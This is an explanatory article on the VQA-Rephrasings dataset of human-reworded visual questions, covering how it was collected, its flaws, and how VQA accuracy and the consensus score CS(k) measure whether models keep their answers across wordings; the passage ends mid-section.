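# Human rewordings of visual questions: the VQA-Rephrasings collection, the consensus score and how often models changed their answers

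## Visual question answering and how its answers are scored

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a free-form question about an image, usually in one to three words. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, proposed it as a task that requires both language and vision but that a computer can still score automatically. A system that understands a question should give the same answer however the question is worded. To test how well systems do this, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, compiled VQA-Rephrasings, which pairs each question with three human rewordings. They took the original questions from an existing dataset, VQA v2, and kept its scoring method.

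One photograph in the VQA v2 dataset shows a skateboarder at a picnic table. A question about it is "What is he on top of?" In the Hugging Face copy of the dataset, six people answered "picnic table", three answered "table" and one answered "skateboard". None of these answers is plainly wrong. A VQA model receives the photograph and the question and has to produce a short answer, which a script compares with the ten human answers.

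Paid online workers wrote the questions and answers. Agrawal and colleagues asked the question writers to stump an imaginary "smart robot" with questions any person could answer by looking at the picture. Ten other workers then answered each question with a brief phrase. The researchers wanted ten answers because people disagree, and because "white", "tan" and "off-white" may all be fair descriptions of the same wall. Since 89.32% of the answers were single words, the researchers could score them by simply comparing strings.

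### The VQA v2 dataset

A model could do well on the 2015 dataset while hardly using the image, a weakness that VQA v2 was meant to repair. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2017) reported that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a", without looking at the image, scored 87%. This was partly because the question writers could see the picture, so they tended to ask about a clock tower, for example, only when there was one.

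Goyal and colleagues looked for a second image for each existing question. They showed a worker the question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original, and asked for one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten new workers then answered the question for the chosen photograph. In one pair, the question is "Who is wearing glasses?", and the answer is "man" for one picture and "woman" for the other. A model that ignores the images gives the same answer for both, so it gets at least one wrong.

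The pairing is incomplete. Workers found no suitable second image for 22% of the original questions, often because the object was too small or the alternative too rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. In about 9% of cases, the most common new answer was the same as the old one. Guessing from the question alone therefore became less accurate but still worked some of the time. A model given only the questions scored 48.21% on the 2015 data, and 43.01% when Goyal and colleagues trained and tested it on the balanced data.

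The official VQA download page and the project's GitHub notes give the size of each part of VQA v2:

| Part | Images | Questions | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 82,783 | 443,757 | 4,437,570 |
| Validation | 40,504 | 214,354 | 2,143,540 |
| Test | 81,434 | 447,793 | not public |

Developers train their models on the training set and check them on the validation set. They submit answers for the test set to a server, which returns a score.

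### How a model of 2018 chose an answer

Most VQA models of the time shared one design, according to Jiang, Natarajan and colleagues (2018) in *Pythia v0.1*. One component turned the question into numbers, another did the same for the image, a third combined the two, and a classifier picked an answer from a fixed list. Pythia, which won the annual VQA Challenge in 2018, was a modified version of the 2017 winner. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017) introduced that earlier model, and *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (Teney, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) explained in detail how it processed a question.

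The first component, the question encoder, splits the question into words, drops any after the fourteenth, and looks up a vector of 300 numbers for each remaining word. These vectors start from GloVe, a public set of word vectors learned from a large body of text, and are adjusted during training. A gated recurrent unit, a small neural network with an internal state, then processes the word vectors in order and updates its state after each one. Its final state, a vector of 512 numbers called *q*, is the only information about the question that the rest of the model receives.

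An object detector marks regions of the image that seem to contain something, such as a table, a cap or a person in the background. It supplies up to 100 regions per image, about 60 on average, and describes each one with a vector *vᵢ* of 2,048 numbers. Earlier models mostly divided the image into a uniform grid instead.

The model next decides how much each region matters for this particular question, a step known as attention. It feeds each *vᵢ* together with *q* through a small learned layer to get a relevance score, then converts the scores into positive weights *αᵢ* that add up to 1. The weighted sum of the regions is a single image vector:

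v̂ = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

Fusion is simpler than it sounds. Two more learned layers, *f_q* and *f_v*, bring the question vector and the image vector to the same length, and the model multiplies them number by number:

h = f_q(q) ∘ f_v(v̂)

The classifier uses *h* to compute a score between 0 and 1 for every answer on its list, and the model outputs the answer with the highest score. The list held the 3,129 answers that occurred more than eight times in the training data. About 7% of the training questions had no correct answer on the list, but using one meant the model never had to compose a phrase. On the official test, the 2017 system reached 70.3% with 30 copies of the network voting together, and Jiang and colleagues reached 72.27% with 30 varied networks. Later models such as BLIP-2 generate their answers as text instead of choosing from a list, as Hugging Face's *Visual Question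 Answering* guide explains.

In this design, a question's wording can affect the answer in two ways, because the vector *q* helps to set the attention weights and is used again in the fusion step. If "What is he on top of?" and "What is the man standing on?" produce different vectors, the model may give weight to different regions of the photograph and also rate the candidate answers differently. The architecture doesn't force questions with the same meaning to produce the same *q*. The model has to learn any such consistency from its training examples.

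### VQA accuracy

The standard score, VQA accuracy, gives partial credit according to how many people gave the same answer as the model. If *m* people did, the basic formula is

accuracy = min(m / 3, 1)

Taken literally, the formula gives full marks to any answer that matches three people's answers. The official procedure is slightly stricter. It leaves out one of the ten human answers, applies the formula to the remaining nine, repeats this for each of the ten and averages the results. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, the purpose is to be consistent with the scores for human answerers. Each of the ten people can be compared with only nine others, so comparing a model with all ten would give it a small advantage.

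Take the answer "table" for the skateboarder, which three people gave. Seven of the ten omissions remove somebody else's answer, so all three matches survive and the score is 1. The other three omissions each remove one "table", which leaves two matches and a score of 2/3. The average is (7 × 1 + 3 × 2/3) / 10 = 0.9. The same arithmetic covers every case:

| People who gave the model's answer | Scores over the ten sets of nine | VQA accuracy |
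|---|---|---|
| 0 | ten sets at 0 | 0 |
| 1 | one at 0, nine at 1/3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | two at 1/3, eight at 2/3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | three at 2/3, seven at 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 or more | ten at 1 | 1 |

An answer earns 0.3 for each person who gave it, up to a maximum of 1. "Picnic table" scores 1 and "skateboard" scores 0.3. A model's overall accuracy is its average score over all questions, usually given as a percentage.

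Before comparing answers, the script makes letters lowercase, removes articles and most punctuation, and turns number words into digits, so that "The picnic table." matches "picnic table" and "two" matches "2". It doesn't account for meaning, so "table" gets no credit for the six people who wrote "picnic table". Its score of 0.9 comes entirely from the three who wrote "table".

Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues (2018), in *The Wisdom of MaSSeS*, criticised the score on several grounds, including that it ignores which answer was most popular. For another photograph in the dataset, six people answered "yes" to "Did the batter hit the ball?" and four answered "no". Both answers score 1, so a model could switch from one to the other without losing accuracy, and anyone looking for changed answers through lost accuracy would miss the switch.

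They also pointed out that a perfect model can't reach 100%, because on some questions no answer was given by at least four people. For example, one question about a photograph of a barn is "Why is there a gap between the roof and wall?" Two people answered "yes", and the other eight all gave different answers, including "ventilation", "airflow" and "to let sunlight in". The highest possible score is 0.6, for answering "yes". This case is extreme, but some disagreement is common. All ten people gave the same answer to only 33% of the VQA v2 questions that Jolly and colleagues examined. One component of their own proposal divides an answer's votes by those of the most popular answer, which would give "table" 3/6, or 0.5, instead of 0.9. VQA accuracy nevertheless remained the usual measure, and Shah and colleagues used it too.

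### One wording per question

VQA accuracy measures how often a model's answer agrees with people's answers to a question as one person phrased it. It can't show whether the model would have given the same answer to another phrasing, because the dataset asks each question in only one form. The paired images in VQA v2 don't test this either, since each pair uses the same question with two different images. The original collection procedure even discouraged repeated questions. Agrawal and colleagues showed each writer the questions others had already asked about the image so that the next one would be different.

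A few near-repeats still appear. In another copy of the validation questions on Hugging Face, one bedroom photograph has both "Is the bed made?" and "Has the bed been made?", as well as "Which room is this?" and "What kind of room is this?" The standard score is calculated separately for each of these four questions. Suppose one model gets both bed questions right and both room questions wrong, while a second gets one of each pair right. Both score 50%, although only the second model's success depended on the phrasing.

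Searching the dataset for questions that happen to reword each other and comparing their scores would not be enough either, because each question has its own ten human answers, and these vary. Two people answered "no" to "Is the bed made?", and four answered "no" to "Has the bed been made?" A model that answered "no" to both would score 0.6 on the first and 1 on the second, only because the human answers differed.

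By 2018, researchers had tested the robustness of VQA models by changing the images or the distribution of answers. *Yin and Yang* (2015) paired clipart scenes that looked as alike as possible but had opposite answers to the same yes/no question, and VQA v2 extended the idea to photographs. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, in *Don’t Just Assume; Look and Answer*, rearranged the VQA data so that the common answers to each type of question differed between training and test. The 2016 challenge winner scored 59.71% on VQA v2 but 36.33% on the rearranged version. These tests exposed models that relied on habitual answers or overlooked details of the picture, but none of them reworded a question while keeping its image and meaning fixed. Shah and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had done so with VQA models.

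## How the human rewordings were collected

Shah and colleagues took their original questions from the validation set of VQA v2, which has public answers and isn't normally used to train models. The set has about five questions per photograph. They drew one at random for each photograph, so that every photograph counts equally. This gave them 40,504 questions, 19% of the total.

Workers first wrote three new versions of each question. Workers then compared the new versions with the originals and marked the bad ones.

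### Writing the rewordings

Workers in the first stage saw the original question and one "expected answer", but not the photograph. VQA v2 has ten answers for every question, and Shah and colleagues refer only to the "true answer". Workers probably saw the most common of the ten, which has its own field in the annotation files, according to VQA's format description.

The answer helps to clarify what a question means. "What is he on top of?" could be about an object or a place, and the answer "picnic table" shows that it is about an object. Because workers couldn't see the photograph, they couldn't mention details that only it showed, but they also couldn't check whether a rewording still fitted it.

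Shah and colleagues reproduce the full instructions in their supplement. They asked workers to write three different versions of each question with the same meaning, and explained that "same meaning" meant the answer had to stay the same. They suggested making the question more succinct, replacing common words with synonyms or changing the order. Workers could also phrase the question as they would have asked it themselves, and a rewording could be shorter than the original.

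Workers then saw three examples of what not to do. The original question was "What color are the plastic utensils?", with the answer "White".

| Invalid rewording | Reason given to the workers |
|---|---|
| "Do you think the plastic utensils are white in color?" | The answer would be yes or no instead of a colour |
| "Plastic utensils, what color?" | It is not grammatical |
| "What color are the utensils?" | It leaves out that the utensils are plastic |

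The last example sets a stricter standard than the definition. If all the utensils in the photograph were plastic, the answer to "What color are the utensils?" would still be "white". Shah and colleagues ruled it out anyway, because the original question was specifically about the plastic ones.

They also warned workers that they would reject submissions that answered the question, left a box blank, copied the original, repeated a rewording or were ungrammatical. Two other rules encouraged variety. "Very minor tweaks" to the wording didn't count as rewordings, and workers were not to use exactly the same strategy for all three.

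The form had three boxes on one page, so one worker normally wrote all three rewordings of a question. The rewordings therefore don't quite show how three different people would ask the same thing. After writing the obvious alternative, a worker has to find two more, and may end up with something like "Is the horse in a running motion?"

Workers didn't always follow the rules on variety, even in the examples that Shah and colleagues printed. Two rewordings of "Is this a low calorie meal?" were "Is this meal healthy?" and "Is this a healthy meal?" Two rewordings of "Would a vegetarian eat this meal?" were "Is this a meal a vegetarian would eat?" and "Would this be a meal a vegetarian would eat?"

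### The trial of the instructions

Before the full collection, Shah and colleagues tried four versions of the form on 50 questions. The first contained examples of both valid and invalid rewordings, with explanations. The second had only valid examples, the third had only invalid ones, and the fourth had none. They inspected the rewordings by hand, judged that the version with only invalid examples had produced the best ones, and used it from then on.

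They give no scores for the four versions, so the choice depends on the designers' reading of a small sample. They don't explain the result either. One possible reason is that workers imitate good examples, which would make their rewordings more alike, whereas bad examples only show them what to avoid. The published form still has a sentence left over from the other versions that introduces two valid examples, but none follow.

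### Checking the rewordings

In the second stage, workers saw an original question with a rewording of it. They marked the rewording invalid if its grammar was wrong or if the plausible answers to the two questions differed, which meant the questions had different intents.

The first stage had produced 121,512 rewordings, three for each question. Workers flagged 1,320 of them, about 1.1%. Shah and colleagues sent these back to the first stage, where workers wrote replacements.

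Such a low rate could mean that the writers did well or that the checkers were lenient. The checkers seem to have been at least somewhat lenient, since the printed examples include ungrammatical rewordings such as "Would turning left considered safe in this picture?" and "What does the orange words read?" The original questions had mistakes too, such as "Was this food cooked in a oven?", though the rewordings of that question have no such mistake. People who use a VQA system will also make mistakes, so an ungrammatical rewording is still a fair test of a model. But if the model then changes its answer, the cause may be the mistake rather than the new phrasing.

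### What the groups look like

An original question and its three rewordings form a group of four wordings. Here are three complete groups from the supplement, with a rough description of each change:

| Original | Rewording | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the nike sign? | Where can I find the nike sign? | Added frame ("can I find") |
| | Where is the nike sign located? | One word added |
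| | What is the location of the nike sign? | "Where" replaced by a noun phrase |
| Is the horse running? | Does the horse appear to be running? | Added frame ("appear to be") |
| | Does it look like the horse is running? | Added frame ("does it look like") |
| | Is the horse in a running motion? | Verb replaced by a noun phrase |
| Is this in a cold climate? | Is the climate here cold? | Word order |
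| | Is a cold climate shown here? | Word order, with a new verb |
| | Is the climate here frigid? | Word order and a synonym ("frigid") |

The simplest changes swap in synonyms. One rewording replaces "children" with "kids", and another turns "How high is the plane in the sky?" into "What altitude is the plane flying at?" Some rewordings change the order but keep nearly every word. One worker turned "Do the pillows match the bedspread?" into "Does the bedspread match the pillows?", and another moved the end of a question to the front, writing "Midnight is in how many hours?"

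Some rewordings add a frame, which is a phrase about seeing, thinking or knowing, as in "Can you see a white colored horse running?" Some frames change the literal form of the question. "Do you know the plane's current altitude?" is literally a yes-or-no question, although most people would take it as a request for the altitude.

Many rewordings combine several changes. For example, "Do you think the planes will land shortly?" uses a new frame, "Do you think", and replaces "soon" with "shortly". The files don't record which kinds of change a worker made, so anyone who wants to know which kinds are hardest for a model has to sort the rewordings first.

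Changes to a question's opening words matter because models could still guess some answers from those words, even in VQA v2. In one group of the collection, "How many parking meters do you see?" becomes "What is the quantity of parking meters present?" A person would count the meters in either case, but a model that relied on "How many" as a signal to give a number would have to recognise the request from other words.

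### Size, length and file format

The collection has 162,016 questions, including the 40,504 originals. Shah and colleagues report an average length of 7.15 words, 13% more than the 6.32 in VQA v2. If that average includes the originals, and the originals are as long as other VQA v2 questions, the rewordings alone average about 7.4 words. So the rewordings tended to be longer, despite the reminder that they could be shorter.

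The extra length was too small to cause technical problems for the models. None of the rewordings that Shah and colleagues printed has more than ten words, and the 2017 challenge winner had a limit of fourteen words per question.

They also compared the shares of nouns, verbs, adjectives and other parts of speech, and found nearly the same mix in the collection as in VQA v2. They concluded that workers had not simply padded the questions with adjectives and adverbs. This check is coarse because it compares totals over the whole collection rather than each rewording with its original. A worker could also pad a question with a phrase such as "Do you think", which contains neither an adjective nor an adverb.

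Jolly and Kapoor, in *Can Pre-training help VQA with Lexical Variations?*, found that question lengths were distributed similarly in the training and validation sets of VQA v2, but differently in VQA-Rephrasings. If a model trained on VQA v2 loses accuracy on the rewordings, part of the reason may be that they are less like the sentences it was trained on.

The questions use the same format as those of VQA v2. Shah and colleagues' dataset page lists fields for the question's text, its ID, the image's ID and the part of the image collection the image belongs to. They added a field, `rephrasing_of`, which holds the ID of the original question. (The page's table spells it "rephrasring_of", apparently a typo.) A program can use this field to reassemble the groups of four, or to separate the originals (ORI) from the rewordings (REP) and score each set on its own.

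### Answers taken over from the original

The list of fields contains no answers. Each rewording inherits the ten answers that people gave to its original question, and Shah and colleagues did not ask ten new people to answer it. A model's answer to the rewording is scored by VQA accuracy against those ten. VQA stores questions and answers separately and links them by question number, so a scoring script can simply follow `rephrasing_of` to the original question and look up its answers.

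Each rewording shares the original question's ten answers, so the same answer always earns the same score within a group. If two wordings in a group score differently, the model must have changed its answer. This doesn't hold for near-repeats such as "Is the bed made?" and "Has the bed been made?", where "no" earned different scores only because each question had its own ten answers. If the second question were a rewording of the first in the collection, "no" would score 0.6 both times.

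Nobody answered the reworded question while looking at the photograph, so reusing the original answers assumes that the rewording kept the original's meaning. Later users of the collection made the same assumption. In *Contrast and Classify*, Kant, Moudgil and colleagues (2020) trained models to be less sensitive to wording and treated all paraphrases of a question as having the same answer for a given image.

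### A test set only

Shah and colleagues used the collection only for evaluation. They mention training on human rewordings as one way to make models more robust, but in the preprint of their paper they object that this takes further human work and so can't always be done at scale. Three rewordings for each of the 443,757 training questions in VQA v2 would come to 1.33 million, eleven times as many as they collected. They trained instead on rewordings that a model generated.

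The original questions come from the VQA validation set, so keeping only the rewordings out of training isn't quite enough. Developers often train on the training and validation sets together before submitting answers to the VQA test server. A model trained this way has seen all 40,504 originals with their answers, which are also the answers to the rewordings. Shah and colleagues therefore reported results on VQA-Rephrasings only for models trained on the training set alone. Jolly and Kapoor also kept the whole validation set out of training.

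Kant and colleagues followed the same rule. To check during training how well their models coped with rewordings, they used validation questions that were not in VQA-Rephrasings, because repeated checks on the test questions could have influenced their choices. They reworded these questions by back-translation, which means machine-translating a sentence into another language and back.

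## Whether the rewordings keep the original meaning

Shah and colleagues reasoned that all the wordings in a group should get the same answer, so a model that changes its answer has made a mistake. *Robust Visual Question Answering* (2023), a survey of the field, repeats this premise. The premise holds only if the rewording asks the same thing as the original. Otherwise a changed answer may be correct, and the model can still lose credit for it because it is scored against human answers to the original question.

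### Rewordings that ask a different question

Some of the rewordings that Shah and colleagues chose to print as examples change the meaning of the question. The table gives five, each with an imagined photograph for which the original question and the rewording would have different answers.

| Original | Rewording | Photograph for which the answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Does this harbor cater to … yachts or fishing boats? | Are there more yachts or fishing boats? | A yacht marina where fishing boats happen to outnumber the yachts |
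| Is this a low calorie meal? | Is this meal healthy? | Salmon with avocado and nuts |
| Are all the ducks swimming? | Are all of the ducks on the water swimming? | Some ducks swimming and others standing on the bank |
| Do the pillows match the bedspread? | Is the pattern on pillows and bedspread similar? | Plain blue pillows on a blue striped bedspread |
| Is this animal dangerous? | Is this animal threatening? | A sleeping lion |

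The shift in meaning would make no difference for many photographs, such as one of a green salad, which is both healthy and low in calories. But with the salmon, a model that distinguished "healthy" from "low calorie" would answer "no" to the original question and "yes" to "Is this meal healthy?" and "Is this a healthy meal?", losing credit on two of the three rewordings. A model that treated the two terms as the same could answer "no" every time and get full credit.

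Rewordings such as "Do you know how many parking meters are there?" are yes-or-no questions only in form. *Fine-tuning vs From Scratch* (Jensen and Plank, 2022) includes a similar example from the collection, "Can you tell me how many lamps are in this picture?", whose correct answer is 2. These questions differ from the forbidden one about white plastic utensils, which already contains the answer and only asks for confirmation. A person asked about the parking meters will count them. A model that answers "yes" has therefore misunderstood the request, and it's fair to mark it wrong, although the mistake doesn't show whether the model can count.

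Phrasings like these still affect some newer models. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) compared eight ways of asking for an object's colour. InternVL-26B succeeded 55–57% of the time on "Can you tell me the color" and "Describe the color", and more than 76% of the time on the other phrasings. Reading the request literally as a yes-or-no question can't fully explain the lower rates, because "Describe the color" isn't one. Qwen2-VL-72B was much more consistent, and its answers to the reworded versions agreed with its answers to the plain question 89–95% of the time.

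Shifts in meaning cannot explain every changed answer. In the example that opens the paper by Shah and colleagues, a model received "What is in the basket?" and three rewordings, and answered "banana", "remote", "paper" and "pizza". One rewording, "What does the basket mainly contain?", is slightly narrower than the original, so a different answer might be defensible. But "What is contained in the basket?" means the same as the original, and the model still changed its answer.

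### Filler, length and mixed changes

Whitehead, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Lexical Perturbations for Consistent Visual Question Answering*, wrote that some of the human rewordings change the meaning of the original question. They also wrote that people who have just read a question tend to produce longer versions of it, many of which only add filler, and that a single rewording may combine new vocabulary, a new sentence structure and an appeal to common sense. They gave examples but didn't measure how common each problem was. These criticisms were part of their case for their own benchmark, which they built by automatically substituting words and phrases.

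The printed examples support the complaint about length. Of the 66 rewordings in the supplement by Shah and colleagues, 39 have more words than the original, 14 have the same number and 13 have fewer. Some of the extra words are filler, as in "Would you say this vegetable is better if cooked?" Mixed changes are also easy to find. "Are the children related?" became "Do those children come from the same family?" This changes the verb and the structure, and arguably narrows the meaning, since cousins are related but may not count as one family.

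Whitehead and colleagues wanted a test that could diagnose a model's weaknesses. If a model fails on the question about the children, that failure alone doesn't show whether the vocabulary or the sentence structure caused it, which is a drawback for anyone trying to repair the model. The failure is still genuine, though, and Whitehead and colleagues used the collection as an additional test of their own training method.

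Shah and colleagues argued that people will ask a VQA system the same question in many different ways, so a useful system has to cope with all of them. People do pad their questions with phrases like "can you tell me", so filler belongs in such a test. However, the workers were only a rough substitute for real users, because they did not see the photograph and had nothing they wanted to know about it.

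This argument doesn't justify rewordings that change the meaning. If someone asks whether a meal is healthy, a system that answers a question about calories hasn't helped them.

The second-stage check should have caught such cases, but it evidently missed the harbour and low-calorie examples, which are in the finished collection. Workers flagged 1.1% of rewordings, a figure that doesn't include any problems they missed. Shah and colleagues don't report how often two checkers agreed, or whether anyone checked the replacements. They also say the checkers saw the two questions but don't mention a photograph, and without one a checker could easily overlook the ducks on the bank.

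### The missing human score

A direct way to test the rewordings would be to have people answer them. Shah and colleagues didn't do this, so there is no human consensus score to compare with the models' scores. If a model answers all four wordings correctly in half of the groups, nobody knows whether people would do so in 80% of the groups or 99%.

To measure this, researchers could show new people a photograph with one of the question's four wordings, without showing anyone two versions of the same question, and score their answers against the original ten. They would need new answers to the original questions as well, because people disagree even when the wording is identical. *Visual Question* (2016) examined 369,861 questions about real images, each answered by ten people, and found that a question most often drew a single answer but regularly drew two or three. If the new answers earned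 credit on 95% of the originals and 92% of the rewordings, only three of the eight percentage points lost on the rewordings would count against them, and the other five would reflect ordinary disagreement.

No one appears to have published an audit or re-annotation of the collection. Jensen and Plank removed 3,492 of the 162,020 questions they counted, but only because the correct answers were missing from the fixed list their models chose from.

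### The highest score a perfect model could reach

It is still possible to work out how much damage a given number of bad rewordings would do. The strictest version of the consensus score, CS(4), is the share of groups in which a model answers all four wordings correctly. Imagine a perfect model that answers every question exactly as worded. Let *e* be the share of rewordings whose meaning has shifted so far that the correct answer no longer earns any credit. If these rewordings occur independently of one another, the model gets credit for any one rewording with probability 1 − *e*. It always gets credit for the original, so its expected score is

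CS(4) = (1 − e)³

At *e* = 5%, for example, this is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. The values of *e* in the table are illustrative because nobody has measured the real one. The last two columns do not assume independence and show the lowest and highest possible results for the same number of bad rewordings.

| *e* | Bad rewordings out of 121,512 | CS(4) if independent | CS(4) if no group has more than one | CS(4) if they fill whole groups |
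|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,215 | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| 5% | about 6,076 | 86% | 85% | 95% |
| 10% | about 12,151 | 73% | 70% | 90% |

A group fails on CS(4) whether it has one bad rewording or three, so the same number of bad rewordings makes fewer groups fail when they cluster. Some clustering is likely, because one worker normally wrote all three rewordings of a question and could repeat the same shift in meaning. For example, two of the three rewordings of the low-calorie question are about health. The figures that assume independence are therefore probably a little too pessimistic for any given *e*.

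Bad rewordings have a much smaller effect on a score that treats each question separately. At *e* = 5%, the perfect model would get credit for 95% of the rewordings but reach only about 86% on CS(4). Part of any gap between the two kinds of score could therefore come from bad rewordings in the collection.

The value of *e* should be smaller than the share of rewordings that change the meaning, because for many photographs the answer stays the same. The consensus score is also lenient, since it accepts an answer that even one of the ten people gave. If they were split between "yes" and "no" on the original question, a model gets credit for either answer to the rewording, whatever the rewording means.

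Results from real models suggest a rough upper limit on *e*. LXMERT, a 2019 model trained on large amounts of paired images and text, scored 60.69% on CS(4) when Jensen and Plank tested it on their slightly reduced version of the collection. If the highest possible score is at least that, the formula gives an *e* of no more than about 15%. This isn't a strict limit, because a model that misses a shift in meaning can score points that a perfect model would lose.

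### Originals with more than one reading

Some of the original questions may already have been unclear. Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019), in *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, studied about 45,000 visual questions on which people's answers differed, a third of them from VQA v2. They asked five workers per question to choose the reasons for the differences from a list. At least two workers chose ambiguity for 81.3% of the questions. One example was "Where are the baby elephants?", which people had answered with "right", "on the grass" and "next to mom and dad".

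That figure covers only questions with differing answers, and it probably overstates how often the language caused the disagreement. Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and colleagues (2022), in *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?*, objected that many of these questions were clear but the photograph didn't settle the answer. They called a question ambiguous only if people had understood it as different questions. For example, people answered "What kind of flowers are these?" with both "daisy" and "purple", because some took it to be about species and others about colour.

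The researchers started from the questions that Bhattacharya and colleagues had labelled ambiguous and used a program to find those whose answers fell into distinct clusters of similar size. Workers then examined 1,249 of these and judged 307, about a quarter, to be ambiguous in this narrower sense. That share isn't an estimate for VQA v2 as a whole, because the researchers had picked likely cases. They also worked with the training set, whereas the questions in VQA-Rephrasings come from the validation set.

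After cleaning, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had 241 ambiguous questions and 629 rewritten ones, each meant to fit only one cluster of answers. For example, "What species of flowers are these?" fits "daisy" but not "purple". They asked people to rate answers to 100 of the questions. Raters accepted answers from two different clusters about equally often for the original wording, but accepted the intended answer significantly more often than the other one for the rewritten wording.

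A rewording can narrow an ambiguous question to one reading. The people who reworded questions for VQA-Rephrasings had a reason to do this, because they saw one expected answer and had to preserve it. For example, a person could answer the original question "Which sign is for a fast food company?" by pointing out the sign on the left or by naming the company. All three rewordings ask for the name, as in "What fast food company is this sign for?"

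A model could answer "purple" to the original question about the flowers and "daisy" to a rewording about their species, and be right both times. The change usually wouldn't lower its consensus score, because at least one of the ten people had probably given each answer. Ambiguous original questions therefore mainly lead to changed answers that don't affect the score. They matter more to anyone who counts every changed answer as a mistake.

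Ambiguity is also hard to notice. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that once they had settled on one reading of a question, it became increasingly hard to see another. In a trial with five workers, pairs agreed on whether a question was ambiguous 73.5% of the time on average. The people who checked VQA-Rephrasings may have had the same difficulty. A checker who read the original question the same way as the writer of the rewording would have had no reason to flag the rewording.

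## The consensus score, step by step

Two models with the same average accuracy can differ in how much their success depends on wording. On VQA-Rephrasings, one model might answer all four wordings correctly in three quarters of the groups and none in the rest, while another answers exactly three of the four correctly in every group. Both are right 75% of the time. The consensus score, which Shah and colleagues introduced with the collection, distinguishes them because it is calculated from several wordings of a question together.

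### The definition

For a group *Q* of *n* wordings, the score is

CS(k) = Σ S(Q′) / C(n, k)

Here *k* is the number of wordings checked together, and the sum runs over every subset *Q′* of *k* wordings from the group. *S(Q′)* is 1 if the model answers every wording in the subset correctly, and 0 otherwise. An answer to a wording *q* counts as correct if its VQA accuracy, *θ(q)*, is above zero. *C(n, k)* is the number of such subsets, so CS(k) is the share of them in which every answer is correct. The number of wordings in a group, *n*, is 4 in VQA-Rephrasings, including the original question.

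For example, a model might be shown a running horse and asked the group of questions that begins with "Is the horse running?" It might answer "yes" to the original question and two of the rewordings, but "no" to "Is the horse in a running motion?"

| *k* | Subsets of this size | Subsets with every answer right | CS(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
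| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each wording belongs to three of the six pairs, so a single wrong answer causes half of them to fail. The score would be the same if the model had answered the original question wrong instead, because the formula treats all four wordings alike.

Only the number of right answers matters. If the model gets *c* of the *n* wordings right, then

CS(k) = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and the score is zero whenever *c* is smaller than *k*. (Kant and colleagues wrote that it is zero when the model answers "at least k" wordings correctly, which is evidently a slip.) A group of four can therefore produce only five sets of scores:

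| Right answers | CS(1) | CS(2) | CS(3) | CS(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The published figures are percentages averaged over all groups. In the opening example, the first model scores 75% at every *k*, while the second scores 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% as *k* rises from 1 to 4.

Researchers now use the same formula to score AI agents on repeated attempts at a single task. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as pass^k. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts, so its pass^8 is C(8, 8) / C(10, 8), or 1/45, which is about 2.2%. Repeating a task shows how much success depends on chance. But a 2018 VQA model always gives the same answer to the same question and photograph, so within a group only a change in wording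 can alter its answer.

### What counts as a right answer

An answer has a VQA accuracy above zero if it matches even one of the ten human answers. For the skateboarder at the picnic table, one of the ten people answered "skateboard" to "What is he on top of?" A model that answered "skateboard" to all four wordings would have a VQA accuracy of 30% on the group and a CS(4) of 100%.

CS(1) is the share of all wordings that the model answers correctly in this lenient sense. It can't be lower than the model's mean VQA accuracy over the same questions, because it counts every partial credit of 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 as a full point. Shah and colleagues report a CS(1) of 63.43% for Pythia, whose mean VQA accuracy over originals and rewordings together works out at 56.67%.

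The consensus score can be higher than VQA accuracy because it gives full credit for answers that earn only partial credit under VQA accuracy. Whitehead and colleagues computed the consensus score for pairs of an original question and an automatically altered version. One of their models, XNM, had a VQA accuracy of 68.3% on the originals and 64.7% on the altered questions, yet its consensus score was 68.8%. A model can't get both questions right more often than it gets one of them right, so the higher score was due only to the difference in credit. Comparing CS(4) with CS(1), rather than with VQA accuracy, therefore shows how much a model loses when it has to get several wordings right together.

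Under the lenient rule, a perfect model can reach 100% on the consensus score even when annotators disagree, whereas their disagreement keeps it below 100% on VQA accuracy. But the rule also lets one careless annotator make a bad answer count.

### Right answers and identical answers

The consensus score is meant to measure consistency, but its formula compares each of the model's answers with the human answers, not with the model's other answers.

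Kant and colleagues reproduce the question "What is the woman taking a picture of?", which people answered with "goose", "swan" and "bird". The table shows what a model would score for several sets of answers to four wordings of this question.

| Answers to the four wordings | CS(1) | CS(4) | Pairs with identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| goose, goose, goose, goose | 1 | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| goose, bird, swan, bird | 1 | 1 | 1 of 6 |
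| goose, goose, goose, boat | 3/4 | 0 | 3 of 6 |
| boat, boat, boat, boat | 0 | 0 | 6 of 6 |
| boat, tree, dog, car | 0 | 0 | 0 of 6 |

The model in the second row changes its answer at every step and still gets a perfect score. That seems reasonable for "goose" and "bird", which can both describe the same animal, but less so for "goose" and "swan". The models in the last two rows both score zero, although one never changes its answer and the other gives a new answer each time.

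The consensus score requires right answers because a model that answered "yes" to every question would be perfectly consistent but useless. CS(4) therefore measures accuracy and stability together, and a low score could come from a lack of either.

### Two reference points for CS(4)

CS(k) never rises as *k* grows. For a group with *c* right answers out of *n*, and *k* no larger than *c*, each score follows from the one before:

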